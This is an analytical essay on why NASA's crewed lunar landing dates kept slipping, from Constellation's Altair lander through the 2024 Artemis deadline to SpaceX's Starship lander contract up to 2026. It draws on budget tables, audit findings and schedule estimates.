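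In December 2008 NASA concluded that it could not carry out the programme within its budget and schedule. It moved the first crewed flight from September 2014 to March 2015 and put off work on Orion's lunar equipment until after that flight, but kept the 2020 landing date. This left less than six years between the capsule's first crewed flight and the landing, compared with seven in the 2005 plan, and NASA had not begun to develop the lander.

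Constellation's manager told GAO that NASA would not delay further to reduce risk, because it would have to keep paying for facilities and contractor staff. When the annual budget is fixed, the extra months of salaries for a late capsule come out of the money for whatever the agency planned to start next, in this case Ares V and Altair.

In February 2009, NASA was still inviting bids for Altair study contracts. Boeing (2009) described the work as evaluating concepts and preparing for the reviews of requirements and system definition, both of which come before KDP B. NASA soon put the contracts on hold. FlightGlobal reported that the first Ares V test flight was scheduled for June 2019 on NASA's charts, which left at most 18 months for all remaining tests and the landing. In July 2009, Seradata (2009) published another NASA schedule, which ran to 2020 but included no milestones for Ares V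 or Altair.

### A smaller budget than NASA had planned on

NASA's leaders had good reason to complain about money. The 2005 study assumed that exploration would eventually receive about $10 billion a year, but the White House's fiscal 2010 budget implied about $7 billion. In a speech in early 2009, Griffin, who had left NASA by then, said that funding for Ares V and other lunar work through 2015 had fallen from roughly $4 billion to $500 million. He said the work could not be done for that amount.

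The American Institute of Physics (AIP) gives the yearly amounts that the White House told Augustine's committee to assume. *How Much Will Constellation Cost* (2010), an AmericaSpace blog post, estimates how much the same budget underfunded Constellation. Both sets of figures are in billions of dollars.

| Fiscal year | Planned exploration budget | Estimated shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 3.96 | No estimate |
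| 2011 | 6.09 | 0.7 |
| 2012 | 6.08 | 1.1 |
| 2013 | 6.05 | 1.2 |
| 2014 | 6.27 | 1.0 |

The budget jumps in 2011 because the Shuttle was due to retire. The estimated shortfall is $4.0 billion over four years, about 16 percent of the planned funding, and most of it would have affected the lunar work. Ares V was to get $25 million in 2011, less than a tenth of what the Bush administration had planned for that year.

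### How CBO moved the landing to 2023

CBO published a new landing date in April 2009. It used the previous year's more generous budget plan, so the result shows how ordinary cost growth would affect the schedule even if NASA got all the money it expected.

The office compared the earliest available cost estimate for each of 72 past NASA programmes with the final cost, adjusted for inflation. Changes ranged from a 25 percent decrease to an increase of more than 250 percent, and costs grew by about 50 percent on average. NASA's plans included reserves to cover only 25 percent growth.

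NASA estimated that a first landing in 2020 would cost $92 billion, including reserves. Without the reserves, which add 25 percent, the estimate is about $74 billion, and cost growth of 50 percent would raise that to $110 billion. The $18 billion difference is nearly two years of the planned exploration budget, but catching up would take longer than two years because other work would have taken part of that budget. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the landing would slip from 2020 to 2023, and the first Orion flights from March 2015 to late 2016.

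NASA planned Constellation at a 65 percent confidence level, a little below the 70 percent its policy calls for today. Its staff said that reserves of almost $7 billion gave Ares I and Orion a 65 percent chance of meeting the March 2015 date. But in the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) sample, costs grew by less than 50 percent in 65 percent of programmes. By that record, NASA needed enough reserves to cover 50 percent growth, twice what it had, to be 65 percent confident. CBO reached a similar figure in November 2008, when it estimated that the two vehicles could need up to $7 billion more.

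NASA officials replied that planning at 65 percent confidence should prevent the cost growth of earlier programmes. That was hard to believe, because NASA's 2009 estimate for a first landing, even without reserves, was already 84 percent higher than the roughly $40 billion implied by its 2004 figures. A design change accounted for some of the increase, but NASA had not yet designed the lander in any detail. The landing could also slip past 2023, since costs had grown by 90 percent or more in one earlier programme in five.

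### When could NASA afford a lander?

The White House appointed Augustine's committee in May 2009. *Space flight panel can't fit lunar mission into NASA budget* (Matthews and Block, 2009) reports that presidential aides privately hoped the committee would recommend replacing Ares I with something cheaper. NASA's *Cruising to the Moon* records that Jeff Hanley, Constellation's manager, was still saying the March 2015 flight was on track. The committee found that NASA had little confidence in that date and almost no spare time in the schedule.

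The Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit research organisation, did the calculations by raising NASA's cost estimates in three steps. Based on the history of NASA programmes, it first added an average of 51 percent for development for a project as immature as Altair, and 25 percent for Orion, which was further along. Moving from the average cost to the 65 percent confidence level added about 10 percent, and delays that spread from one project to another added about 10 percent more. For Altair, the three increases together gave about 1.8 times the original estimate (1.51 × 1.1 × 1.1).

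The analysts then worked out when each budget could pay for each vehicle. The totals below cover human spaceflight from 2010 to 2020.

| Budget | Total | Ares I and Orion ready | Crewed landing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2010 plan | About $100 billion | 2017 to 2019 | Well into the 2030s, if ever |
| Rising to $3 billion a year above the plan | About $128 billion | 2017 | Mid-2020s |
| No limit | About $145 billion | Late 2016 | Early 2020s |

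Under the first budget, Orion would have been ready only after NASA abandoned the International Space Station, which the spacecraft was supposed to serve. Another $28 billion would have moved the landing up by around ten years, because the existing budget already covered everything except the lunar vehicles. A further $17 billion would have moved it up by only a few more years.

The committee also tested a plan with a cheaper set of rockets. It dropped Ares I, bought crew flights from companies and kept the station until 2020, but the fiscal 2010 budget still left no money for a lander in the next two decades.

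### Money or engineering?

Constellation's supporters saw the committee's findings as a defence of the programme. Scott Pace, who had worked on space policy in Bush's White House, argued in MIT Technology Review (2009) that if the technical programme was not broken, the government should keep the policy and change the budget. Augustine told Congress that the programme was "soundly managed" and could meet its objectives with adequate funds, according to GPS Daily's *Funding Shortfalls Have Hurt NASA's Constellation Program* (2009).

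Lack of money only partly explains the delays to Ares I and Orion. Their 2007 budget was well below the funding projected in the 2005 study, but over the next three years they received the amounts planned in the 2007 budget. Orion's schedule also required NASA to design test articles, run tests and build flight hardware at the same time, with three months between the end of qualification and the first launch. After comparing the schedule with past programmes, the independent reviewers thought a delay of almost 18 months was most likely.

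For the lander, the two studies can be used to roughly separate the effect of cost growth from that of a smaller budget. Augustine's committee put the gap between the fiscal 2010 budget and the unlimited case at $45 billion through 2020. CBO's figures put cost growth beyond the reserves at $17.9 billion over the same years, or about $21 billion after inflation of 2.4 percent a year. Cost growth therefore accounts for a little under half of the gap. Most of the other $24 billion probably reflects the smaller budget, though the two studies covered slightly different work and used different growth figures.

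The smaller fiscal 2010 budget added more delay than cost growth did. The cost growth CBO estimated delayed the landing by three years on its own. With the smaller budget as well, the delay grew to more than ten years, because a programme with less to spend each year takes longer to cover the same overrun.

Some of the "shortfall" was money Congress had never approved. NASA chose a landing date that depended on the $10 billion a year anyway, even though CBO had warned about the cost in 2004, before NASA chose the rockets. The same problem recurred in 2019, when NASA had to ask for lander money after the White House had announced the landing date.

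The White House proposed cancelling Constellation on 1 February 2010, calling the programme "over budget, behind schedule, and lacking in innovation" (Than 2010, *Obama Scrubs NASA's Manned Moon Missions*). Two days later, NASA administrator Charles Bolden told employees that the decision was final, according to SpaceNews. NASA had spent five years and $9 billion on the programme. Orion survived and became the Artemis capsule, but Altair did not. The cancellation came in the budget for fiscal 2011, the year NASA had planned to give the lander its first $100 million.

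## The 2024 landing goal, 2019 to 2021

After Constellation, NASA planned for a time to send astronauts to an asteroid boulder in lunar orbit, without landing on the Moon. President Donald Trump made the lunar surface the destination again in December 2017. By early 2019, the agency had a provisional plan to land a crew in 2028, according to *Bridenstine Talks Moon by 2024, Slams Indian ASAT Test*.

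Vice President Mike Pence rejected the 2028 landing date on 26 March 2019, in a speech in Huntsville, Alabama, home of the NASA centre that manages the SLS rocket. He complained that the landing would come 11 years after the president's order, whereas Apollo had needed eight. He told NASA to land astronauts within five years "by any means necessary". If it could not, he said, "we need to change the organization, not the mission".

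Pence gave several reasons for the hurry. China had landed a robotic craft on the far side of the Moon, Russia was charging more than $80 million for each astronaut's seat to the space station, and the first flight of SLS had just slipped to 2021. He also blamed complacency at home.

None of this explains why the deadline was five years away rather than six or seven, but the presidential calendar might. A second consecutive Trump term would have ended on 20 January 2025, so a landing in late 2024 would have come in its last months, and one in 2028 would have come under a successor. Pence did not give this as a reason, and the timing does not prove a motive. Kennedy's public deadline, by contrast, was eleven months after the last day he could have been in office.

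NASA's administrator, Jim Bridenstine, accepted the goal in a statement the same day (NASA, 2019). He promised an uncrewed first flight of SLS with the Orion capsule in 2020 and a crewed flight to the Moon's vicinity by 2022. NASA had just spent two weeks studying whether commercial rockets could launch Orion instead, and had found none that could do it on time and within budget. The landing therefore still depended on SLS, whose delays Pence had complained about.

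### A deadline before a budget

The White House had written its budget for a slower programme. On 11 March it had requested $21.0 billion for NASA for fiscal year 2020, $481 million less than Congress had voted for 2019 (Smith, 2019, *NASA's FY2020 Budget Request*). In May it asked for another $1.6 billion, including $1 billion for landers and $651 million for SLS and Orion, and scaled back Gateway, a small space station planned for lunar orbit.

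For fiscal 2020, Congress gave NASA almost exactly the total the White House wanted but allocated it differently. Landers received $600 million of the $1 billion requested, and Bridenstine said NASA would have to see what it could adjust, Foust reports in *The challenges facing Artemis in 2020*. Congress also barred NASA from committing more than half of the Artemis money until the agency submitted a multiyear plan, according to *Artemis Wins Only Lukewarm Support in Final NASA FY2020 Appropriation*.

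For fiscal 2021 NASA requested $3.4 billion for landers, and Bridenstine warned that it needed the full amount to land in 2024. In July 2020 the House Appropriations Committee offered $628 million. *House Appropriators Criticize “Ominous” Shift in NASA’s Priorities* (2020) reports that the committee ranked science and education above Artemis but still added $400 million to the request for SLS. The Senate's version included $1 billion for landers. In December the two chambers settled on $850 million, while SLS, Orion and their ground systems all received at least what the White House had requested, according to SpaceNews.

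Over the two years NASA asked for $4.4 billion for landers and got $1.45 billion, or 33 percent. According to The Planetary Society's *Congress Comes Through for NASA Science, But Not Artemis*, the second vote "functionally closes the book on the 2024 goal", which had been doubtful even with full funding. NASA kept the goal for almost eleven more months.

The gap widened in later years. The table compares, in billions of dollars, the lander budget in NASA's September 2020 Artemis plan with the amounts NASA OIG expected a year later.

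| Fiscal year | NASA's 2020 plan | Expected in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 3.2 | 0.9 |
| 2022 | 3.6 | 1.2 |
| 2023 | 4.1 | 1.3 |
| 2024 | 3.6 | 1.6 |
| 2025 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| Total | 16.2 | 7.0 |

NASA planned for spending to peak mid-project and fall as the first flight approached, as is usual for a development project. Under the 2021 figures, spending would have kept rising, and the largest sum would have come in the fiscal year after most of the work for a 2024 landing had to be finished.

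### One company instead of two

NASA invited lander bids in October 2019 and received five. In May 2020 it hired three of the bidders to work on their designs: Blue Origin for $480 million, the engineering firm Dynetics for $240 million and SpaceX for $140 million. NASA planned to choose two of them for full development, one to land astronauts in 2024 and the other to demonstrate its lander in 2026.

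In April 2021 NASA awarded only one contract, worth up to $2.9 billion, to SpaceX. The Inspector General attributed the decision partly to the 2021 budget. Two development contracts would have needed large payments in the first years, and Congress had provided a quarter of the money for the first year. The shortfall over two years was $2.95 billion, about the full price of the SpaceX contract.

With only one company building the lander, NASA had no substitute if that company was late. Flights had failed in both of NASA's programmes for buying cargo and crew flights to the space station, but in each case a second company could keep flying.

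It is less clear that the shortage delayed SpaceX's lander. NASA maintained that it had enough money for the company's one crewed demonstration, because the fixed price of $2.9 billion fit within even the reduced budget. But NASA had to push back several milestones to match the smaller yearly funding.

### What had to happen by the end of 2024

The Inspector General's audit preserves most of the lander's schedule for a 2024 landing, but the dates come from versions of the plan made between December 2020 and August 2021.

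| Step | Planned date |
|---|---|
| Starship and its booster fly to orbit | End of 2021 |
| KDP C sets the baseline | July 2022 |
| Propellant transfer in orbit | Late 2022 |
| Critical design review | April to June 2023 |
| Uncrewed demonstration | About July to October 2023 |
| Lander ready for the crewed mission | September 2024 |

SpaceX planned to fly its crewed mission 1.2 years after the uncrewed demonstration, while recent NASA spaceflight programmes had taken about two years to get from a test flight to an operational one. SpaceX's plan implies that, for a crewed launch between September and December 2024, the demonstration would fly between July and October 2023, at most six months after the critical design review.

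NASA had at first planned to save even more time. GAO's *NASA Lunar Programs* (2019) found that the agency had eliminated all uncrewed demonstrations of the lander in response to the new deadline. Each stage would have been tested in space for the first time on its way to meet the astronauts. NASA later restored an uncrewed landing with SpaceX's contract.

The designs were also less mature than NASA had wanted. It had asked bidders for proven technology so they could avoid long development work, but only 4 of the 11 critical technologies in the three companies' proposals were mature when they started in May 2020, according to GAO's *NASA Lunar Programs* (2021).

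Astronauts also needed new spacesuits. NASA was developing the suits itself and had planned to have them ready for the Moon by 2028, so the new goal cut four years from that schedule. By the autumn of 2021, NASA expected delivery in December 2024. Engineers would then have to fit the suits to the mission's other systems, so the mission could not fly before May 2025, even if the lander was ready on time.

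### The rocket and the capsule

NASA planned two flights of SLS and Orion before the landing mission, Artemis III. Artemis I would send an empty capsule around the Moon, and Artemis II would carry a crew there without landing.

In 2014 NASA set a baseline date of November 2018 for the first SLS launch, with an internal goal of December 2017. By October 2019 the planned date was June 2020, and NASA was already reconsidering it. In early 2020 it set a new baseline of November 2021. During a test firing in January 2021 the rocket's main stage shut down after about one minute of a planned eight, and engineers had to repair a valve before repeating the test in March. Hurricanes and the pandemic caused further delays. Artemis I flew on 16 November 2022, four years after the original baseline date and one year after the revised one.

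Costs rose too. By May 2021 GAO expected SLS and its ground systems to exceed their original development estimate by more than $3 billion. In November NASA raised its estimate of Orion's development cost from $6.7 billion to $9.3 billion. NASA had bought both vehicles on cost-plus contracts with award fees. Boeing, which builds the main stage of SLS, earned an average of 86 percent of the available fees and a "very good" rating while it was three years behind schedule.

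A delay to Artemis I also delayed the flights after it. To save money, NASA planned to remove electronics from the first Orion and install them in the second, so the Inspector General expected Artemis II to need about 27 months of preparation after Artemis I. Ground crews would then need another 6 to 12 months to prepare Artemis III. The landing would therefore come at least 33 months after Artemis I, which had to fly by March 2022 for a landing in December 2024. It flew eight months after that, which on the same assumptions puts the earliest landing in August 2025. The 33-month minimum was not absolute, because NASA had begun buying a second set of electronics so that the second Orion would not have to wait for parts from the first.

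### What the auditors expected

In December 2019 GAO reported that the people running the lander programme had already raised concerns about being ready by 2024 and hoped that earlier studies and advice from industry would save time. NASA also had no cost estimate for the landing mission. It was writing requirements for individual spacecraft before it had finished those for the mission as a whole, and GAO warned that this could reveal mismatches late in the work. A similar problem soon occurred on the Gateway station. NASA had settled the requirements for its power module before those for the station, and correcting two mismatches added $30 million to a fixed-price contract.

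In February 2020, before NASA had hired the three design companies, it received a schedule risk analysis that found a lander would probably not be ready until mid-2026. NASA's human exploration directorate had requested the analysis from the Aerospace Corporation, which had done the calculations for Augustine's committee. A schedule risk analysis resembles the joint confidence calculation but estimates only the date. In December 2020 SpaceX did its own analysis and concluded that a 2024 landing was possible.

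In May 2021, GAO compared the lander's schedule with those of NASA's major projects launched since 2010, which had taken almost 87 months on average from project start to launch. NASA was allowing 64 months for the lander, which, unlike most of those projects, had to support a crew. The review that would set the lander's baseline was already 16 months behind the original plan.

In November 2021 NASA's Office of Inspector General compared the lander's schedule with spaceflight programmes of the previous 15 years. Those programmes had taken about 8.5 years from contract to first operational flight, roughly twice what NASA was allowing. The office called the schedule unrealistic and estimated a delay of up to 3.4 years, but it credited SpaceX with unusual speed. Its staff had visited the company's factories that August and found that SpaceX had already built 20 Starship prototypes and 100 engines.

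The table shows the landing dates these figures imply. GAO's average starts in May 2019, 64 months before the planned launch, and the durations measured from contract award start in May 2020.

| Basis | Landing date |
|---|---|
| NASA's target | End of 2024 |
| Aerospace Corporation analysis | Mid-2026 |
| Average NASA project, 87 months | August 2026 |
| Apollo's lander, 6 years 8 months | January 2027 |
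| Inspector General's longest delay, 3.4 years | First half of 2028 |
| Average spaceflight programme, 8.5 years | November 2028 |

The estimates differ by more than two years, partly because they are based on different comparison projects, but even the earliest is 18 months after the target. To meet the 2024 date, SpaceX would have had to build its lander about two years faster than Grumman built Apollo's, for a programme with far less money.

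### The protests and the lawsuit

Within weeks, Blue Origin and Dynetics protested the choice of SpaceX to GAO, which rules on bid protests separately from its audits. NASA had to suspend the contract while it waited for a decision. GAO rejected both protests on 30 July 2021. Dynetics accepted the ruling, but Blue Origin sued in the Court of Federal Claims in August.

SpaceX needed as many as 14 tanker launches to fuel one lander, and NASA had not required a flight readiness review before each of them. Blue Origin argued in its complaint that this broke the competition's rules and that it would have proposed an entirely different design if it had known the reviews would not be required, according to The Space Review's *Resetting Artemis* (2021). A judge dismissed the case on 4 November.

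Five days later Bill Nelson, administrator under President Joe Biden, announced that the landing would come no earlier than 2025. He said NASA had lost nearly seven months to the litigation, during which it could not legally discuss the lander with SpaceX. He also blamed Congress for providing too little money and said the Trump administration's target "was not grounded in technical feasibility", as SpaceNews reported. NASA also cited the pandemic and the difficulty of first-time development.

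### How much of the delay was legal?

Adding the seven months of litigation to the end of 2024 gives July 2025, so the litigation alone could account for the date Nelson announced, but not for the later dates the auditors expected. More than a year before anyone filed a protest, the Aerospace Corporation had estimated that the lander would be ready 18 months after the deadline. Adding seven months to that estimate gives January 2027, or 25 months late, and the litigation makes up 28 percent of that delay. It would make up 17 percent of the Inspector General's longest delay, 41 months.

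Both shares are probably too high, because other work was late at the same time. The spacesuits could not fly before May 2025, regardless of the litigation. If the suits had been the only other problem, the litigation would have delayed the landing by two months, from May to July 2025. SpaceX also kept building Starships at its own expense throughout the dispute, and it fired the six engines of its first orbital vehicle the same week as Nelson's announcement.

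The suspension delayed work that SpaceX could not do alone. NASA and SpaceX had to exchange design data before NASA could hold the review to set a baseline, which it had scheduled for eight months after the work began. Between January and August 2021, the planned date of that review moved from January 2022 to July 2022.

Underfunding also explains only part of the delay, since the mid-2026 estimate came ten months before Congress cut the 2021 request. Of the reasons NASA listed, the infeasible date explains the most. Nelson could easily admit that one because his predecessors had chosen the date, but his own replacement date was not much better supported. Six days after the announcement, the Inspector General published his forecast of a delay of several years and recommended that NASA draw up a realistic schedule with enough margin, which NASA agreed to do.

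### Did the early date help?

Defenders of dates like 2024 argue that they bring attention, money and speed, even when an agency misses them. NASA did move quickly at first. It published a draft request for lander bids four months after Pence's speech and had three companies at work within 14 months, whereas Constellation ended after five years without a contract to develop Altair. Foust judged that by the end of 2019 NASA had most of what the first landing needed under contract, or soon would have. Some of the speed came from simpler purchasing. NASA bought the lander as a single system instead of stage by stage, and it awarded the contract for Gateway's living quarters without a competition, citing the schedule.

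The funding was more modest. The Planetary Society's *NASA Rings in the New Year with $22.6 billion* called the $600 million "not a great start", but said that NASA was actively pursuing a crewed lander for the first time in more than half a century, a claim that overlooks the Altair studies. NASA's total budget grew by 5 percent in fiscal 2020 and 3 percent in 2021, compared with 89 and 101 percent in the two years after Kennedy's speech. Congress was also more willing to pay for SLS and Orion, which already had contracts and workforces, than for the lander.

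The effect on the landing itself is harder to judge. The White House's extra money let NASA begin supporting crewed landers three years earlier than it had intended, yet NASA is again aiming for 2028, the year in its plan before the speech. The original plan was probably also too optimistic, and ordinary delays have probably used up the three years. A lander that began in 2023 and took the average 8.5 years would carry its first crew in late 2031. It is also possible, though less likely, that the early start gained nothing.

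If so, the early start was worthwhile, but that does not justify keeping the 2024 date until November 2021. When the Aerospace Corporation reported in February 2020, Congress had already voted the first $600 million, and NASA could have changed its target to 2026 without losing any of it. NASA kept 2024 and used that date to argue for $3.4 billion. Congress provided a quarter of the request, so by the second year the deadline was no longer helping NASA get much money.

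## The Starship lander contract, 2021 to 2026

NASA already had a contractor for its lander when it gave up the 2024 landing date. It chose SpaceX in April 2021 and exercised a $2.9 billion option on the company's contract in July, the month GAO rejected the two protests. By March 2026 the price had risen 6 percent, while the landing had moved from 2024 to 2028. SpaceX submitted most of its early paid work ahead of schedule, and by NASA's formal measure the lander is not late. But by mid-November 2026 SpaceX had not carried out a propellant transfer that it once planned for 2022.

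### What SpaceX has to deliver

NASA is buying a service from SpaceX and will not own the hardware. It sets high-level requirements, and the company decides how to meet them. SpaceX must design and build the lander, land one without a crew, and then take astronauts to the surface and back. GAO reported in November 2023 that the contract also lets NASA's engineers follow the work, including parts of SpaceX's own commercial development that affect the lander.

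The lander is one variant of Starship, a vehicle that SpaceX is also developing to carry satellites, cargo and people for its own business. A booster called Super Heavy launches it, and both stages use Raptor engines, which burn liquid methane and liquid oxygen. Starship needs more propellant in orbit before it can leave for the Moon, so SpaceX is developing two further variants, a tanker and a depot. GAO described the mission as SpaceX planned it in 2023:

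1. SpaceX launches the depot into low Earth orbit.
2. Tankers follow one after another, dock with the depot and fill it.
3. The lander launches without a crew, takes on propellant from the depot and flies to an orbit around the Moon. It can wait there for up to 90 days in case SLS or Orion is late.
4. Orion arrives with the astronauts, and two of them go down in the lander for six and a half days.
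5. The lander brings them back up to Orion.

NASA knew that the Starship lander would need an unusual number of launches, and acknowledged in its April 2021 selection statement that the launches and propellant transfers made delays more likely. It accepted that risk because the hardest operations would happen in Earth orbit, where problems are easier to overcome than near the Moon. This is a good argument about safety but a weaker one about dates, because a failed transfer in Earth orbit would delay the landing even though it would endanger nobody.

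NASA pays SpaceX an instalment each time it accepts a payment milestone. If a prototype explodes, SpaceX has to pay for the next one.

### One test after another

Before astronauts can land, SpaceX has to get through a series of tests, and each depends on the ones before it.

NASA officials told GAO that Starship's tests are "sequentially linked". Starship must first reach orbit, then stay there much longer than a satellite launch requires while its very cold propellant warms up and boils away. Two Starships must find each other, dock and transfer propellant, and SpaceX must be able to measure how much arrived. Tankers must fill a depot before the uncrewed demonstration, which must take place before the crewed landing.

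A failure early in this sequence therefore delays every later step. SpaceX's 2021 plan left roughly 9 months between the propellant transfer and the uncrewed landing, and about 14 months between that landing and the crewed mission. If the transfer happens a year late, the crewed mission is also delayed by a year, unless SpaceX can shorten those gaps. A late spacesuit, by contrast, doesn't delay the mission as long as the suit is ready before the lander.

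Failures can also force SpaceX to redesign vehicles it is already building. GAO warned that if the docking hardware did not work as expected in space, Starship might need significant modifications. For this reason, NASA officials said in 2023 that SpaceX had to demonstrate propellant transfer before completing the critical design review.

SpaceX representatives told GAO that the basic technology for propellant transfer was neither new nor unique and mainly needed engineering time. NASA documented limited progress and noted that nobody had flown these storage and transfer technologies together in a system like this one. Both descriptions are fair. Spacecraft have transferred conventional propellants in orbit since 1978, according to Space Daily's *The biggest unproven technology standing between Starship and Mars* (2026), but never hundreds of tonnes of very cold methane and oxygen between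 two large vehicles.

The first full Starship launch, in April 2023, was seven months late, and this delayed later tests. A fire in the booster led to a loss of control, and the vehicle's safety system destroyed it about four minutes into the flight. The Federal Aviation Administration, which licenses commercial launches, listed 63 corrective actions for SpaceX to take before it could fly again. The second flight came seven months later, on 18 November. NASA delayed the propellant transfer and many other tests because they depended on the first flight. In July 2023, it also put the whole lander schedule under review, including the planned landing in December 2025.

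### Early payments and late tests

GAO's report of November 2023 contains two records of SpaceX's progress that are hard to reconcile at first.

| Measure, as of autumn 2023 | Result |
|---|---|
| Completed payment milestones for which SpaceX submitted its work early | About 74 percent |
| Interim milestones SpaceX reported completing since June 2022 | 20 |
| Key events delayed by 6 to 13 months | 8 of 13 |
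| Key events still to come before the landing planned for December 2025 | 8 |

Part of the explanation is that the 74 percent covers only completed milestones, so it leaves out any that SpaceX had not yet finished, however late they were. Suppose a hypothetical company has 40 milestones due by a certain day. It has finished 17 early and 6 late, and the other 17 are overdue. It can correctly report that it submitted 74 percent of its completed milestones early (17 out of 23), although it was early on only 43 percent of those that were due (17 out of 40). GAO does not say how many of SpaceX's milestones were overdue, and the 74 percent would be the same whatever the number.

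The interim milestones and the key events also cover different kinds of work. GAO says the interim milestones helped mature the design and reduce development risk. A company can do much of that work in its own offices and factories, often in the order it chooses. The key events include test flights and major reviews, which need many parts of the system to be ready at the same time. Finishing a component study two months early does not bring the landing forward if the project is still waiting for an orbital flight.

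Money probably adds to the difference. A company paid for each accepted milestone has a reason to finish whatever it can finish quickly. This is useful because it keeps cash coming in and settles design questions, but it also means that payments can run ahead of the landing schedule. In 2023, an official could look at the payments to judge whether SpaceX was earning its money, but the next test in line was a better guide to the landing date. That was still the first test, more than two years after NASA had signed the contract.

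The design reviews were also late for a landing in 2025. SpaceX passed its preliminary design review in November 2022, after 42 months of a planned 79, or 53 percent of the schedule. NASA's major projects reach that review after 35 percent of their schedules on average. If 42 months were 35 percent of the lander's schedule, the project would take 120 months and finish in May 2029. This comparison shows how much faster than usual the remaining work would have to go, but it is too crude to use as a forecast. SpaceX builds and flies prototypes before its design reviews, so it may have less left to do afterwards than a typical NASA project.

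### The December 2023 baseline

At the end of November 2023, NASA was still publicly planning to land astronauts in December 2025. In December 2023, at Key Decision Point C for the lander, senior NASA officials committed to a date of February 2028 for a "lunar orbit checkout review", 26 months after the public landing date. At this review, NASA would confirm that Starship was ready to receive a crew from Orion. The officials put the joint confidence level, the calculated chance of meeting both the date and the cost, at 70 percent.

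NASA then moved its public target to September 2026, still 17 months before the baseline. It did not widely publicise the baseline, which SpaceNews reported only after GAO included it in an annual assessment on 20 June 2024. Two weeks before that assessment, Cathy Koerner, who ran NASA's exploration programmes, repeated the 2026 date to a National Academies board. But she also said that the lander faced "a lot of technical challenges" and that the next major milestone was a propellant transfer test in early 2025.

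NASA confirmed GAO's figures but said the landing was still on schedule for September 2026. It called the 70 percent level a conservative approach that "assumes broad risk realization", meaning that many of the problems planners had listed would happen.

NASA did not publish the chance of meeting September 2026, but it can be roughly estimated from the baseline. Suppose the possible completion dates follow a normal curve and the chance of finishing by February 2028 was exactly 70 percent. February 2028 is then 0.52 standard deviations above the mean. If the standard deviation is 12 months, September 2026 is 0.89 standard deviations below the mean, which gives about a 19 percent chance of finishing by then. If it is 18 months, the chance is about 34 percent. The target would have had even odds only if the standard deviation were about 32 months, which is a lot for a project expected to take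 around four years. The true chances could be somewhat higher, because 70 percent was the chance of meeting both the cost and the date.

NASA can reasonably give its engineers an early date to work toward while committing to a later one, as James Webb did in the 1960s. But Webb told Kennedy the odds of meeting each date. In 2024 the public heard only the early date until an auditor published the later one.

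The baseline also set the cost at $4.9 billion, which is $2 billion more than SpaceX's option. About $0.9 billion of the difference is for the 2020 design contracts with three companies. The remaining $1.1 billion or so is mostly for NASA's side of the work, including its project office. A fixed price does not protect NASA from increases in its own costs during a delay, because the agency has to keep paying its staff until the lander is ready.

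The board that reviewed the lander for the December decision recommended that SpaceX use the results of its propellant transfer tests in the critical design review, which was then planned for 2025. The review therefore depended on tests that SpaceX had not yet flown, and those tests required reaching orbit, which it had not yet done.

### Four lost vehicles in 2025

SpaceX did not attempt the propellant transfer in early 2025. That year it lost three Starships in test flights and a fourth on the ground, when a nitrogen tank failed, according to GAO's July 2026 assessment. Fuel leaks caused the March loss, and SpaceX later welded the fuel joints in a new version of the Raptor engine. After other design changes, it made successful suborbital flights in August and October. The nitrogen tank problem then recurred as SpaceX prepared for ground tests ahead of the next flight, which did not happen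 until May 2026.

SpaceX builds many prototypes, flies them early and changes the design after each flight, so it expects to lose some. NASA's lander officials said that even the failed flight of April 2023 had provided data on loading propellant, launch operations and the engines. The number of explosions is a poor measure of schedule progress, because a lost prototype delays the landing only if it delays the next test that the landing depends on.

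Starship losses in 2025 delayed the propellant transfer test. isstracker.pl's *Report criticizes delays in Artemis lunar lander development* puts the delay at a year, from March 2025 to March 2026. NASA officials told GAO that SpaceX's difficulties in 2025 had put the lander at significant risk of missing a 2028 landing, and that the agency needed a faster approach.

Another drawback of frequent redesign is that success with one version does not fully carry over to the next. SpaceX caught three of its first-version boosters at the launch tower and flew two of them again. It began flying the third version of the booster in 2026 but had not recovered one by mid-November. NASA officials expected technical problems with this version too.

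### The inspector general's report of March 2026

On 10 March 2026 NASA's Inspector General published the audit that ruled out a June 2027 landing with SpaceX's vehicle. NASA OIG's page for the audit, *NASA’s Management of the Human Landing System Contracts*, states that problems with the landers "will delay planned Artemis launch dates". Bloomberg's *SpaceX’s Starship Moon Lander Likely to Face More Delays* (2026) reported that it was not yet clear whether SpaceX could meet the new target of 2028.

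In the audit, the Inspector General credited fixed prices with controlling costs. SpaceX's contract had grown by $253 million, according to isstracker.pl. If that is a 6 percent increase, the original value was about $4.2 billion, well above the $2.9 billion option. The difference probably comes from later work on the same contract, since NASA had also planned to use Starship for its second landing. Even if the whole $253 million was for the first landing, it would be less than 9 percent of the option. NASA's cost-plus contracts for SLS and Orion did much worse, so the Inspector General's praise for cost control is justified.

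According to the audit, as quoted by NASA Watch, the price grew little partly because NASA negotiated "mutually beneficial contract changes at no cost to the government". New Space Economy reports that the delivery date in the contract moved from June 2025 to September 2026 at SpaceX's request, which may have been one of these changes. If so, SpaceX gained 15 months without any effect on the price, and anyone who compared its progress with the revised date would have found a smaller delay.

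NASA OIG also reported that NASA had committed nearly $7 billion to lander development since 2019 and expected to spend more than $18 billion on both companies' landers through fiscal year 2030.

The audit raised doubts about how much the uncrewed demonstration would prove. Starship has to lift off from the Moon, but it does not have to reach lunar orbit or dock with anything. SpacePolicyOnline reports that SpaceX can also leave out the life support system, the airlock and the elevator. On a crewed mission, astronauts will need the elevator to descend about 35 metres to the surface from the cabin at the top of the 52-metre vehicle. If it fails while they are outside, they have no other way back in.

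A lighter lander also needs less propellant, so SpaceX can fly the demonstration with fewer tanker launches than the crewed mission will need. All these reductions make the demonstration easier to fly on time, but they leave more for the crewed mission to do for the first time. A problem that the demonstration could have exposed may appear in the last months before the landing, when there is least time to fix it.

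NASA and SpaceX also disagreed about whether the lander would meet a requirement for manual control. The Inspector General found that this risk was getting worse and wanted a solution before the critical design review. Without one, SpaceX might have to make late design changes or, to protect the schedule, ask NASA to waive the requirement. NASA granted such a waiver for SpaceX's Crew Dragon capsule, but the company had flown a cargo version for years before the capsule carried people.

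Successive plans for the lander show how far its main events have moved.

| Event | Plan in 2021 | Plan in mid-2024 | Plan in early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propellant transfer | Late 2022 | Early 2025 | March 2026 |
| Critical design review | April to June 2023 | 2025 | August 2026 |
| Uncrewed demonstration | About July to October 2023 | Not published | End of 2026 |
| Crewed landing | End of 2024 | September 2026 | 2028 |

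Between August 2021 and March 2026, a period of 55 months, the planned date of the propellant transfer test slipped by about 40 months, so the test came only about three months closer for each year that SpaceX worked. The latest date was already out of reach when the audit appeared, because it called for a transfer between two Starships in orbit that same month and no Starship had yet been in orbit.

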